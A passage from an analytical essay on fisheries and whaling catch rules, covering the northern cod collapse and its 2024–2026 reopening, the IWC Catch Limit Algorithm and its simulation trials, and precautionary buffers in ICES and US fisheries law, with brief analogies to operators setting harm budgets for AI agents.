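- 170,000 tonnes, the catch at F = 0.40, twice the target.

CAFSAC added that catches did not need to come down to the target rate in 1991. As a result, the next committee, of industry and government representatives, never considered 100,000 tonnes. It debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000, with little information on how likely the stock was to grow under each option or what risk each carried. The minister chose 190,000, more than any of the scientists' options.

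The halfway option followed a standing rule that closes half the gap between the quota and its target each year. A quota of 200,000 tonnes with a target of 100,000 would fall to 150,000, then 125,000, then 112,500. If the stock shrinks in the meantime, the target falls too, and the quota stays above it throughout. An operator who phases in a cut to an agent's budget while the damage continues would have the same problem.

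Hutchings and colleagues argue that the advisory system failed to pass on the uncertainty. Assessment documents often gave a single view of the stock, with no confidence intervals and no indication of how much the result depended on the assumptions. The more detailed subcommittee reports were not public. A panel of independent scientists had concluded in 1987 that the data were consistent with a twofold range of fishing mortality, and a minister choosing between 150,000 and 200,000 tonnes needed to know that. Hutchings and colleagues also accuse the department of suppressing dissent. In 1995, for example, officials reprimanded a scientist for telling a newspaper that overfishing alone had caused the collapse. Hutchings had a stake in that argument because he had published the same conclusion, but the sequence of options for 1991 shows a serious failure even if nobody acted in bad faith. Unlike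 Peru's government, which had overruled a clear warning, Canada's minister received advice that no longer contained most of the warning.

The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*, an article based on interviews with scientists and an industry executive. The closure was meant to last two years. A government press release projected that spawning biomass could grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. That required an annual growth rate (r) of 0.8 to 1.1, while research on northern cod put r between 0.09 and 0.17. The release's "high" and "low" projections were the outputs of two versions of the model, although they looked like a range of uncertainty. The moratorium lasted 32 years, with limited inshore fishing for most of that time.

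### What caused the collapse

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued from 1994 that overfishing was the primary cause of the collapse. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) tested the main alternative, a shortage of young fish, on six Canadian cod populations. They found no drop in recruitment and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop. This contradicts Baird and colleagues, who attributed the decline of the late 1980s to two very weak year-classes. Myers and his co-authors suggest that crews were throwing young cod overboard, which kept those fish out of the catch records and made the year-classes look weak in estimates based on the catch.

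In support of this, they showed that young cod died at high rates where adults did too. The evidence is suggestive, but if the adult figures were calculated by assuming constant natural mortality, as was usual at the time, any extra natural deaths would be counted as fishing deaths. A natural cause that killed both young and adult cod could then produce the same result.

The official model now points to a surge in natural deaths. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the natural mortality of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At those rates, the share of fish surviving natural causes for a year would fall from more than two-thirds to 8%. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991. But the loss of capelin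 explains only part of the surge. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) accepts that some of the apparent natural deaths may be unreported catches.

A third dispute is whether reliance on trawler data contributed to the collapse. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the stock from survey data alone and compared the results. He agreed that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size had been a significant factor in the collapse.

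The surge in natural mortality came at the end, so it cannot explain why fishing had run at twice the target rate since 1977. It may explain why a shrinking stock crashed and why it failed to recover once fishing had nearly stopped, though fishing had already left few spare adults to survive a bad period. Shelton's finding is easier to accept because the assessors had corrected most of their error by early 1989, more than three years before the closure. Misleading catch rates help explain the quotas up to 1988, but ministers chose the quotas for 1989 to 1991 when they had much lower figures available.

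### Reopening under a lower limit

Canadian policy divides stocks into three zones. A stock below the limit reference point is in the Critical Zone, where it suffers serious harm. A stock above a second, higher boundary, the upper stock reference, is in the Healthy Zone, and one between the two boundaries is in the Cautious Zone. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the stock's average spawning biomass in the 1980s. In 2023, scientists extended the assessment model back to 1954, added data on capelin and young cod, and replaced the limit with 40% of the biomass that supports the maximum sustainable yield.

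The change moved the stock out of the Critical Zone without any increase in the stock itself. Under the old model, the 2021 spawning biomass was 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the old limit. Under the new model, it was 368,000 tonnes, or 1.16 times the new limit. These ratios imply that the limit fell from about 790,000 tonnes to about 317,000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributed the improvement to the lower limit.

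There was a reasonable case for lowering the limit. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in the ocean had put the old rebuilding target out of reach. But an MSY-based limit depends heavily on the model. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025) compared versions with different assumptions about natural mortality. Across these versions, the MSY-based limit varied by about 260,000 tonnes and a recruitment-based limit varied by 48,000. Paul Regular, who leads the stock's assessment team, recommended keeping a recruitment-based limit. Participants in the review meeting preferred the MSY-based limit because it takes more of the stock's biology into account.

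Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) estimated a 22% chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone and found that it was more likely to shrink than grow by 2027, even without fishing. The government still reopened the commercial fishery in June 2024, which Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The Government of Canada announces the historic return* (2024) called a historic milestone. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that the department had recommended keeping the moratorium, while political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". Noel Cadigan, who had built the previous assessment model, was "baffled", according to Saving Seafood (2024).

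The government defended its decision in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note*, saying it had weighed the science alongside the needs of coastal communities. Its best argument was probably that fishing made little difference. The stock's chance of being in the Critical Zone by 2027 was 42% with no catch and 52% if the catch doubled to about 27,000 tonnes. The first quota was about 19,000 tonnes, only about 6,000 more than the inshore fishery had been allowed under the moratorium. A year later the government doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes.

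### Three estimates of the same fish

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) reported a retrospective pattern opposite to the one in the 1980s, with each assessment raising the biomass estimates and lowering the limit. The next assessment reversed the revisions to past biomass. The table gives spawning biomass, in thousands of tonnes, from three successive assessments and the limit each implies.

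| Start of year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |
| Implied limit | 276 | 259 | 238 |

The estimate for 2022 fell by almost half between the second assessment and the third. The 95% confidence interval for that year was 433,000 to 677,000 tonnes in the second assessment and 198,000 to 410,000 in the third. These ranges don't overlap, so the intervals left out the largest source of error.

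The 2026 revision came after scientists excluded all tagging data from 2020 onwards to stop the estimates from fluctuating. Researchers tag cod and count how many tags fishermen return. Catches had risen in recent years, but tag returns had not. Taken at face value, this means that the fleet catches a small share of a large stock, while the survey and the catch records implied heavier fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada calls the exclusion an interim measure and says that someone still has to find out why returns stayed low. Fishermen may be reporting fewer tags, or cod may have moved beyond the survey area.

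Excluding the tags was defensible, and it lowered the estimates for past years, which someone hoping for a larger stock would not have wanted. It also changed the estimated trend. The 2025 assessment showed a stock that had been roughly flat since 2017, while the 2026 assessment shows one that has nearly doubled in four years. The retrospective pattern has gone, but Sinclair's team warned in 1990 against mistaking consistency for truth, and nobody yet knows which data were wrong.

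The limit also kept falling. Estimates of the MSY biomass are sensitive to natural mortality, recruitment and fish size, and northern cod have become smaller for their age. As a result, according to the 2026 assessment, the stock's perceived status has improved more than its biomass alone would justify.

In 2026 the scientists placed the stock in the Healthy Zone for the first time since the moratorium, with a probability of 70%. That zone begins at 80% of the MSY biomass, which is twice the limit. Oceans North's *New DFO Definitions Don't Mean Northern Cod Population Is Healthy* (2025) notes that managers set this boundary in 2025 and that industry can influence it in a way that it cannot influence the limit. With the limit implied in 2024, the zone would begin at about 552,000 tonnes, just above the 2026 stock estimate of 542,000 tonnes.

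An operator could easily do the same thing to an impact budget by accident. If one model produces both the harm estimate and the threshold for acceptable harm, and someone refits it every quarter, the agent can go from over budget to well within budget without changing its behavior. Recalculating old results with the new threshold, and new results with the old one, would expose the change.

### The 2026 quota

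On 12 June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) defends the decision as grounded in peer-reviewed science and puts the total harvest rate at 12%. The inshore crews' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the assessment behind the decision, and its president says in *Northern cod healthy zone* (2026) that harvesters had been reporting signs of recovery for years. These crews benefit from a larger quota, but the inshore fleet was also right to be pessimistic in 1986.

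Oceans North (2026), the conservation group, had asked the department to hold total removals at 42,867 tonnes. It cited uncertainty in the model and wanted to see the stock grow for longer before catches rose. It also objected that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which may add thousands of tonnes, and which the government had just expanded to seven days a week. Oceans North expects total removals to rise by about 55%, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. That is close to the third row of the official projections for 2029:

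| Total removals per year (tonnes) | Chance of decline from 2026 | Chance of being in the Healthy Zone | Chance of being in the Critical Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 60% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 53% | 8% |

On these figures, the increase adds about eight percentage points to the risk of decline and two to the risk of serious trouble, a modest added risk for 50% more fish. Unlike the minister who set the 1991 quota, the minister also had odds for every option. But those odds are only as reliable as the model, and they assume that capelin stay near their recent levels, which have been close to the highest since the collapse. According to the assessment, the projections leave out the uncertainty about capelin.

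A rougher test is to assume that the scientists are as wrong now as they were in 1987, so that the spawning biomass is really 60% of the estimate. Removals of 66,000 tonnes would then take about 20% of it a year, slightly more than the old target rate was meant to take but far less than the fleet took in the late 1980s. The quota therefore seems to leave some room for a large error, but little for one combined with a run of bad years.

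The decision is also easy to revisit, because Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* covers a single season and scientists now usually assess the stock every year. Canada still has no formula, agreed and tested in advance, for how far the minister should cut the quota if the next assessment is worse. The 2026 assessment lists both the target biomass and the maximum removal rate for northern cod as "not defined".

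## Whaling: a catch rule tested by simulation before use

Since the early 1990s, whale scientists have had the kind of catch formula that Canada still lacks for northern cod. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments set up under a 1946 treaty to regulate whaling, asked for it after two earlier systems had failed. Its scientists simulated a century of whaling under each candidate rule, using invented populations and deliberately bad data, and recommended the rule that performed best. The Commission accepted the rule but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

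### Two systems that failed

From the 1946/47 season, Antarctic whaling had a single quota, measured in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, traces the unit to pre-war agreements among whaling companies to limit their oil output. The first quota was 16,000 units, which allowed anything from 16,000 blue whales to 96,000 sei whales. Fleets could fill most of the quota with fin whales and still kill the last blue whales they met, so the limit protected no particular species. The whaling countries also insisted on a total that was far too high. The International Whaling Commission did not set limits by species until 1972, five years after it had fully protected blue whales in the Southern Hemisphere.

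An impact budget that adds up different harms in dollars has the same weakness. The parts-buying agent could stay within its monthly budget of $20,000 in damage while doing all of that damage to one small supplier.

In 1974 the Commission adopted a procedure based on each stock's MSY. Whalers could take up to 90% of the MSY from a stock at or above the size that produces it. Below that size the limit fell steeply, reaching zero for a stock 10% smaller. Scientists could not reliably estimate a stock's MSY, the size that produces it or the size before whaling began, all of which the procedure required. Each yearly revision of the estimates could sharply change the quota of a stock near the threshold. By the early 1980s the Commission's Scientific Committee could hardly agree on advice for any stock still open to whaling.

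The procedure let whaling continue where the evidence was poorest. Holt's *Dealing in Whales* reports that when scientists could find no trend in a stock's abundance, they provisionally classed it as fit for whaling and set the limit at the average of past catches. For one stock of minke whales, that limit was 1,790. Six years later, the Scientific Committee doubted that the stock was unaffected by whaling. Partly because of such disputes, the Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, a decision known as the moratorium.

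### A century of simulated whaling

The Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years on a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. It wanted stable catch limits, a low risk of depleting any stock and the highest continuing yield compatible with both. Five scientists or pairs of scientists each proposed a rule, and the Committee tested them all in the same way. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, describe the test, which they later reran with funding from Norway's fisheries ministry:

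1. A computer model creates a whale population, with ages and sexes, whose true size and productivity the experimenter knows.
2. The program generates a survey estimate of that population, usually every five years, with random error.
3. The candidate rule sets a catch limit from the survey estimates and the record of past catches alone.
4. The program removes that many whales, moves the population forward a year and repeats the process for 100 years.
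5. The experimenter runs the whole century again, a hundred times or more, with new random errors.

The trials started from populations of different sizes and productivities, and many added a fault or a shock:

| Problem | What the trial simulated |
|---|---|
| Biased surveys | Estimates 50% too high, or 50% too low |
| Wrong catch history | Records showing half the true past catch |
| Changing environment | Carrying capacity doubling or halving over a century |
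| Disasters | Events that halve the population, about once in 50 years |
| Sparse data | Surveys every ten years |
| Severe depletion | A population starting at 5% of its unexploited size |

The trials that used incorrect catch data turned out to be realistic. The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

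The five rules were hard to compare because a developer can make any rule safer by having it allow less whaling. *The RMP's Catch Limit Algorithm*, a blog post (David, 2006), reproduces the Committee's account of how it solved this. Each developer tuned their rule to three levels of caution, so that in one reference trial the median population after 100 years was 60%, 66% or 72% of its unexploited size. The Committee then compared rules with similar risk on 18 statistics from 12 trials, and also required acceptable results in further trials with harsher assumptions.

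Justin Cooke's rule has a crude built-in population model, with no ages or sexes and only two population quantities to estimate. The Committee chose it over its competitors because it gave good results even when its assumptions were wrong, whereas the cod assessors had aimed for the best estimate of the stock.

The trials described so far assume that the scientists know which stock each whale belongs to. If two stocks share a feeding ground, whalers can exhaust the smaller one while the total looks healthy. The Committee therefore runs separate simulations for each region, mainly of how stocks mix there, before it recommends the rule.

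### The Catch Limit Algorithm

The core of the procedure is Cooke's rule, the Catch Limit Algorithm. It uses the number of whales caught in each past year and abundance estimates from sighting surveys, along with the errors in those estimates. It does not use catch rates, which had misled the cod assessors. Huseby and Aldrin (2006) give the formulas and usual settings in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, which describes a program based on the Commission's published specification.

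The calculation starts from a close relative of the Schaefer model:

P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184 µ P(t) [1 − (P(t)/P(0))²]

- P(t) is the number of whales in year t, and P(0) is the number before whaling.
- C(t) is the catch in year t.
- µ is productivity, roughly the share of the stock that whalers could take each year at the MSY.

The program covers every value of µ from 0 to 0.05 and every value of D, the present population as a share of P(0), from 0 to 1. It also allows for surveys that overcount by up to two-thirds. It starts by treating all these possibilities as equally likely, then uses the survey data to update their probabilities. The updated probabilities are called the posterior distribution. The program gives the surveys unusually little weight in this step by treating their standard errors as four times as large as reported, so one survey that is high by chance cannot raise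 the catch limit much.

For each combination of µ and D, the program works out the limit that would apply if that combination were true:

L = 3µ(D − 0.54)P when D is above 0.54, and L = 0 otherwise.

Cooke had proposed stopping all catches from stocks below 50% of their unexploited size, and the Commission raised the threshold to 54%. The catch limit is zero at D = 0.54 and rises smoothly above that, without the sudden drop in the 1974 procedure.

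If scientists knew everything exactly, the stock would settle where the catch equals growth:

3µ(D − 0.54) = 1.4184µ(1 − D²), so D ≈ 0.75.

Productivity cancels out, so fast- and slow-growing stocks would both settle at three-quarters of their unexploited size. Whalers would get about 86% of the MSY. If the scientists estimated µ at twice its true value, the stock would still settle at 67% of its unexploited size. In the Schaefer model, a constant fishing rate of twice the MSY rate drives the stock to zero.

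Since nobody knows µ or D exactly, each possible L has a probability. The program sets the limit at a percentile slightly below the median of that distribution. Huseby and Aldrin give 0.4102 as the usual setting, which means a 41% chance that the correct limit is lower than the one set. Aldrin and colleagues give 0.4015 for the Commission's chosen tuning. Fisheries law has since adopted percentile buffers too.

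For simplicity, suppose that a stock has 10,000 whales, that µ = 0.02, and that only D is uncertain. Then L = 600 × (D − 0.54). The table shows the limit for three levels of uncertainty about D, all centred on 0.70, with every value in the range equally likely. The last column uses the percentile that Norway has chosen.

| Range of D | Limit at 0.4102 | Limit at the median | Limit at 0.5222 |
|---|---|---|---|
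| Exactly 0.70 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 85 | 96 | 99 |
| 0.40 to 1.00 | 64 | 96 | 104 |

For the bottom row, the 0.4102 percentile of D is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.4102 = 0.646, so the limit is 600 × (0.646 − 0.54) = 64 whales. Greater uncertainty about D cuts the limit by a third, even though the best guess is unchanged. If at least 41% of the probability lay below D = 0.54, the limit would be zero.

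The limits for real stocks are also small. Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* reports what the same algorithm produced in 2019. The limit for sei whales was 174 out of an estimated 34,718, or 0.5% of the stock. For minke whales it was 180 out of 20,513, or 0.9%. Both calculations used a looser tuning than the one the Commission chose.

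### Limits that shrink without surveys

A catch limit normally stays fixed for two to six years, until scientists recalculate it with new survey data. In the version Gambell describes, once more than ten years have passed since the last survey, the limit falls every year by 20% of the average catch of the preceding ten years. If whalers had been taking 100 whales a year under a limit of 100, the limit would fall to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then zero, unless someone carried out a survey.

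Under the 1974 procedure, whalers could sometimes keep taking their average past catch when evidence was lacking. The phase-out gives anyone who wants to keep whaling a reason to pay for surveys.

The survey's coverage matters. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, the experts who reviewed the 2019 minke limit found that it depended heavily on whale numbers in the Okhotsk Sea, where the latest survey was from 2003. A clock that restarts after any survey in the region could restart even when one part has gone unsurveyed for years.

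An agent's budget could likewise shrink when nobody measures the agent's effects. The parts-buying agent's allowance might drop by a fifth for each month in which nobody called the twenty suppliers on the manufacturer's list. An operator who forgot about the agent would come back to find it idle, a much smaller nuisance than six months of unmeasured damage.

### Who uses the rule

The Commission accepted the procedure but would not set catch limits until it had also agreed on inspection and observation. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* covers the negotiations from 1994 to an impasse in 2006. Governments disagreed about observers, DNA registers, costs and whether an agreement should end the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a package that would have ended it, but the vote was 23 in favour and 29 against, short of the three-quarters majority required. IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International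 Convention* shows that a later proposal to set catch limits for certain species also failed, at the Commission's 67th meeting.

Individual governments have applied the algorithm themselves. Norway uses it to set its minke limits. The 1946 treaty lets a government escape a new regulation by objecting in time, and Norway objected when the Commission classed north-east Atlantic minke whales as a protected stock, so the classification does not bind Norway, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad. Japan left the treaty in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters under the limits above, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan has since extended the method to fin whales. Iceland planned to rerun the regional trials for fin whales at the 60% tuning but had not finished by 2012, according to that year's meeting record from NAMMCO (2017), the North Atlantic body for marine mammals.

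### Norway's looser tuning

The Commission chose the 72% tuning, the most cautious of the three, but Norway and Japan use the 60% tuning, the least cautious. A government that can pick its own tuning can allow more whaling and still say it follows the Commission's method.

Norway's defence is that the labels mislead. Whale populations change so slowly that a century is too short for them to settle, so Aldrin and colleagues extended the simulations to 300 years:

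| Percentile used | Median population after 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4015 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.4629 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.5222 | 60% | 73% |

The three tunings end at almost the same level, near the 75% that the formula gives with perfect knowledge. The reference trial is also pessimistic because it assumes an MSY rate of only 1%, the lowest in the Committee's trials. In trials with a rate of 4%, populations stay considerably larger. The Committee says that 72% was never a management target, although Gambell, writing from the Commission's office, had described it as one. When the IWC's scientists evaluate variants of the procedure for a particular region, they run both the 60% and the 72% tunings for comparison. Some scientists think even the official version is too strict. David quotes the fisheries modeller Doug Butterworth as saying that it would waste much of a potential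 harvest.

This defence is sound for where the population ends up, but weaker for how low it falls before then. In the reference trial the population reaches its lowest point shortly before year 100, and the looser tuning leaves it smaller at that point. Six of the Committee's eight risk measures concerned the lowest point in the century, and only two concerned the final level. For a slow-growing stock, Norway's choice therefore carries more risk on the measures that counted most in the selection.

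A percentile above 0.5 also undoes part of the design, because the limit then rises as knowledge gets worse, from 96 to 104 in the earlier example. Aldrin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest fixing the percentile at 0.5 and making the formula steeper, but both steeper versions they tested would let the population settle at a lower level. Norway could instead move to 0.5 and keep the present slope. In the example, this would lower the limit of 104 whales by eight.

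### From whales to tuna

Fisheries scientists now call this method management strategy evaluation. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) uses it for some of its stocks and, unlike the whaling body, sets quotas based on the results. In its measure governing Atlantic bluefin tuna, ICCAT (2023) notes that its members often struggled to agree on a quota from scientific advice.

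North Atlantic swordfish is a recent case. ICCAT's *NSWO MSE* lists the goals its members set for a catch rule. The rule had to give at least a 60% chance that the stock would be neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, and less than a 15% chance that it would fall below the limit reference point. The members also wanted high and steady catches within those bounds. They chose from four finalist rules in 2024. The chosen rule uses one input, an index of abundance that combines several data series, and sets the catch at one of 11 levels, so small movements in the index do not change the quota.

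The rule's first run gave a quota of 14,769 tonnes a year for 2025 to 2027, according to ICCAT's draft measure. Members must adopt the quota the rule produces unless their scientists find exceptional circumstances, according to an earlier ICCAT draft (2024). This removes the kind of yearly bargaining that had kept Canada's cod quotas high. It is not yet known whether the rule helps the swordfish, because the first three-year cycle has not finished. A newer rule covers South Pacific albacore. WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure* (2025), from the body that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, allows up to a 20% risk of breaching the limit.

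### Failures nobody simulated

Simulations can only include the failures their designers think of. Rochet and Rice (2009) ask in the subtitle of *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation* whether the method is "ignorance disguised as mathematics".

The whale trials do have gaps. They assume that whalers take exactly the number allowed, when Soviet fleets had been under-reporting their catches and the anchoveta fleet had landed well over its quota. The surveys in the trials that Aldrin and colleagues list may be biased, but in none of them does the bias grow over the years, as it did in the cod trawlers' catch rates. The simulated disasters halve a population, which is mild beside the surge in natural deaths that the official model now estimates for northern cod. (Whales live much longer than cod and are unlikely to die off that fast.)

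The Commission covered part of the first gap by other means. It agreed that the algorithm's output is the total number of whales that people may remove, and it lists the deaths to take into account when setting the commercial limit, including those from ship strikes and fishing nets. Insisting on inspectors makes sense for the same reason, though some governments also used the issue to keep the moratorium in place.

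The objection is weaker against a rule that responds to feedback than against a one-off forecast. The algorithm does not need to identify why a population is shrinking. If disease, noise or a shortage of krill reduced the number of whales, the next surveys would find fewer of them and the limit would fall, though slowly, because the algorithm gives each survey so little weight. The failures to worry about are therefore those that distort the surveys or do their damage before the next few are complete.

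Someone also has to decide which scenarios to test. The Scientific Committee's regional trials include a wide range of theories about how stocks mix. Japan's team dismissed some as closer to speculation and kept only those it considered reasonably supported by data. That may be good science, but it also makes the test easier to pass, and Japan, which made the selection, wanted to catch the whales. ICCAT's clause on exceptional circumstances has a similar weakness. It lets scientists respond when something happens that no trial covered, but it also gives members who dislike a quota grounds to dispute it.

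An operator could test an agent's budget the same way, on a simulated fleet of agents with faulty harm estimates, but would have much less evidence to build the simulation from. Whale biologists can argue that a baleen whale population's MSY rate probably lies between about 1% and 4% a year, and the trials cover that range. Nobody has a comparable range for how much harm an agent might do after its next upgrade. A simulation would have to allow for an upgrade that makes an agent worse by as much as GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test.

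## Safety margins in fisheries law since 1995

The whale formula lowers the catch limit when the evidence gets poorer. In 1995 governments wrote that idea into a fishing treaty, but without a formula. Fisheries scientists in Europe and the United States have since developed formulas for it. Both the European and American formulas calculate a safety margin from σ (sigma), a measure of how far a stock estimate is likely to be from the truth. If σ is too small, the margin will be too small as well.

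### The UN Fish Stocks Agreement

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) sets rules for stocks that straddle national waters and the high seas, and for long-distance migrants such as tuna. It came into force in December 2001, more than six years after governments adopted it. Most of its rules apply only on the high seas, but Article 6, on the precautionary approach, also covers these stocks inside national waters.

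Under Article 6, governments must be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They may not use a lack of data as a reason to delay setting a limit. (The whaling commission's 1974 procedure had done roughly the opposite.) For a new fishery, governments must set cautious limits as soon as possible and keep them until they have enough data to judge the effect of fishing. If a natural event badly harms a stock, they must take emergency measures so that fishing does not add to the damage. A rule like that would have required Peru to act on its scientists' warning in March 1972.

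Under Annex II of the treaty, governments should use two kinds of reference point, limits and targets. The risk of crossing a limit should be "very low", and fishing should not exceed a target on average. Governments must agree in advance what they will do when a stock reaches either. If the data are too poor to calculate a limit, governments must set a provisional one, which they may base on a similar, better-known stock.

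The annex also calls the fishing rate that produces the MSY a "minimum standard" for limits, meaning the least strict limit allowed. A government may set a lower limit but not a higher one. In the worked example, managers should allow a rate no higher than F = 0.2, whereas Peru's advisers had treated the equivalent catch as the goal. The biomass that produces the MSY can still serve as the target for rebuilding an overfished stock.

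The treaty never defines "very low", so bodies can set different thresholds and still say they follow it. ICES, which advises on north-east Atlantic quotas, uses 5%, while the tuna commissions accept up to 15% or 20%, depending on the stock.

### The precautionary biomass

ICES (2017) uses one set of reference points for precaution and another for the MSY. The most basic is Blim, the spawning biomass below which a stock is likely to reproduce poorly. To allow for error in the biomass estimate, ICES adds a higher threshold, the precautionary biomass:

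Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the latest spawning biomass estimate. Magnusson explains in *Bpa*, a page of software documentation, that comparing a stock with this threshold shows whether scientists can be at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim.

The formula assumes that errors multiply, so an estimate is as likely to be double the truth as half of it. On a logarithmic scale the errors then follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. The true biomass therefore has a 5% chance of being less than the estimate times exp(−1.645σ). Bpa is the estimate at which that product equals Blim. With σ = 0.2 the multiplier is exp(0.329) = 1.39, so a stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes needs an estimate of at least 139,000 tonnes. The margin is 18% with σ = 0.1 and 64%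 with σ = 0.3.

The assessment model usually supplies both the biomass estimate and σ, so σ cannot include errors in the model's own assumptions. For northern cod, the 2025 assessment's confidence interval for the 2022 biomass implies a σ of about 0.11. Under the ICES formula, which Canada does not use, that would put the precautionary biomass 21% above the limit. The next assessment cut the biomass estimate by almost half. After a revision of that size, a stock estimated to be exactly at its precautionary biomass would be 37% below its limit.

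The limit may also be too low. An ICES workshop found that ICES sets Blim inconsistently, often below 10% of unfished biomass. Limits elsewhere are often around 20% (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024, *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*). A 39% margin on top of a 10% limit gives 13.9% of unfished biomass, a level at which many other fisheries managers would still consider a stock to be in serious trouble.

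ICES applies its 5% standard to the fishing rate too. It starts from the rate that gives the largest long-run yield and lowers it if simulations show more than a 5% chance of the stock falling below Blim. It has used the program EQSIM to do this for over three-quarters of the stocks with good data. *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) checked the results for four stocks against a simulation that works more like the whale trials, adding error to each year's estimate and including the delay between data and quota. For three of the four stocks, the chance of falling below Blim was more than 5%.

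Four stocks are a small sample, and the alternative simulation also takes a shortcut, adding noise to the true biomass instead of repeating the whole assessment. But the delay is real, and the check shows that leaving it out can matter. Winker and his co-authors want ICES to treat the MSY rate as an upper limit for its advice instead of a target, which is much the same as what Annex II recommended thirty years earlier.

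### Catch limits in the United States

In 2006 Congress amended the main US fisheries law to require annual catch limits. The system that followed has four parts:

- The overfishing limit is the catch that would result from fishing the estimated stock at the MSY rate.
- The acceptable biological catch is a lower figure, recommended by a committee of scientists to allow for uncertainty.
- The annual catch limit is the figure that a regional council of officials and industry representatives adopts. It may not exceed the scientists' recommendation.
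- Accountability measures say what happens when boats reach or exceed the limit. Managers may close the season early or deduct the excess from the following year's limit.

The ceiling on the council's choice is probably the most important of these. Ministers in Europe and Canada have set quotas above the scientific advice, but a US council that wants a higher quota must first persuade the scientists to raise their recommendation.

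Many councils set the buffer by choosing P*, the probability of overfishing that they will accept. If errors again follow a bell curve on the log scale, then

acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × exp(zσ),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the area to its left. For P* = 0.45, z is −0.126. With σ = 0.36 the multiplier is exp(−0.045) = 0.956, a cut of 4.4%. For P* = 0.40, z is −0.253 and the cut is 8.7%. An overfishing limit of 100,000 tonnes would therefore become 95,600 or 91,300. At P* = 0.50, the highest value that federal guidelines allow, there is no cut at all.

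| σ | Cut at P* = 0.45 | Cut at P* = 0.40 | Cut at P* = 0.30 | Cut at P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 4.4% | 8.7% | 17.2% | 44.7% |
| 0.50 | 6.1% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 56.1% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 22.4% | 40.8% | 80.7% |

The 40% figure is the chance of fishing above the MSY rate, while ICES's 5% is the chance of the stock falling below Blim. Fishing slightly above the MSY rate for a year does little harm, but a stock below Blim may struggle to reproduce. A more serious weakness is that when P* is close to 0.5, the catch hardly changes as uncertainty grows. When σ doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, a council using P* = 0.45 lowers its catch by only about 6%, which adds little of the extra caution that Article 6 requires when information is poor.

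### Where sigma comes from

The σ of 0.36 comes from a 2011 study led by the US government biologist Stephen Ralston. His team took Pacific coast stocks that scientists had assessed several times and measured, on the log scale, how much the biomass estimates for the same past year differed between assessments. An operator who keeps old estimates of an agent's harm could calculate σ in the same way, from the differences between first and later estimates.

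This method captures some errors that a single assessment's confidence interval leaves out, such as those from changing the model. It still tends to underestimate the uncertainty, because successive assessments share most of their data and many assumptions, so they can agree and still be wrong, as Sinclair's team had warned. The method also compares only biomass estimates, although the overfishing limit depends on the MSY rate as well. The council responsible for the US Pacific coast has since raised its standard σ for well-studied stocks to 0.5.

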